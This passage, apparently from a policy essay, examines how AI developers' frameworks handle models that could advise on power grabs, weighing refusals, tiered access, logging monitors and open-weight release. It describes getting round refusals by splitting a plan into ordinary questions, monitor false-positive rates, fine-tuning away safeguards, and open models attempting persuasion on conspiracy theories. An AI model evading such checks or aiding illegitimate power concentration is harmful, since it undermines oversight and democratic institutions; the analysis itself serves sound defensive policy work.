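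Google's framework does little about the people Forethought worries about most, such as executives who would misuse a model inside the company. It relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by insiders, and it requires safeguards against misuse only when the company releases a model to outside users.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, also lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks they should assess. A company that follows the Code therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework omits it.

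None of these documents treats strategic planning as a dangerous capability in its own right. The closest entries are OpenAI's research on long-range autonomy and Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which both mainly concern what a model might do by itself. An AI adviser could find a lawful way to pack an electoral commission without manipulating anyone, and so without crossing any threshold for manipulation.

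Rules about a model's behaviour come closer to covering such a case. Martorell and colleagues note that under Anthropic's constitution, its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI has a rule against eroding civic participation. These rules apply however skilled the model is, but they require it to judge whether a request is legitimate, often from one side's account of a dispute.

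### Refusals, tiers and logs

A determined user can avoid many refusals by dividing a plan into ordinary questions. The minister who wants to postpone an election could ask, on separate days, which members fear losing their seats, what the emergency powers allow, and how other governments have explained delays to voters. A historian or an opposition researcher might ask all three. Forethought acknowledges that help with a coup can look much like help with lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only over many sessions.

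Tiered access gives stronger models to users whom the developer has verified. This suits a field such as virology, where few people need the most dangerous knowledge. But in politics, millions of people have good reasons to want strategic advice, and the most dangerous users, such as a malicious head of government, would pass the checks most easily. Tiered access would reduce the danger from such a leader only if the opposition, the courts and the auditors had the same level of access.

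Logging can reveal patterns that refusals don't catch, but it works poorly when a large public uses the system. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is part of a harmful plot, and an automatic monitor flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and almost 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Reviewers would do much better with the few hundred people who have the most powerful version, because they could read everything those people asked and compare it with their official duties.

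It also matters who reads the logs, because the opposition's questions to a strategic adviser would reveal its plans. A government that could read them would gain more than it would from a better adviser of its own. For sensitive uses, Forethought proposes having several independent parties do the monitoring. For ordinary citizens and rival political parties, strict privacy may be safer than close monitoring, even though it would let some fraudsters go unnoticed.

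### Models that anyone can retrain

None of these limits works on an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot read its logs or close a user's account, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Google's framework acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards. The retrained GPT-4o shows that users can also remove safeguards through a company's fine-tuning service, though the company can improve its filters or withdraw the service.

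Many open models may refuse little to begin with. In a small project for the training organisation BlueDot, Begmuratov tested four such models on 100 conspiracy theories, and they attempted persuasion 85 to 100 percent of the time.

Users can also add skill to an open model. Researchers have trained small open models to persuade, and Mantic trained one to forecast. A developer that keeps a strategic adviser closed therefore delays the spread of its skill until open models can match it.

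Under its framework, Google counts a new release as adding less risk if another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for any one decision, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

Open models also offer some protection against a coup, because a government cannot easily take them away from the opposition or read the opposition's prompts. They offer less protection if the government has a much better model, or far more computing power to run the same one. Open release therefore helps fraudsters and small groups most where their victims have no organised defence, and helps democratic institutions most when open models are nearly as good as the best closed ones.
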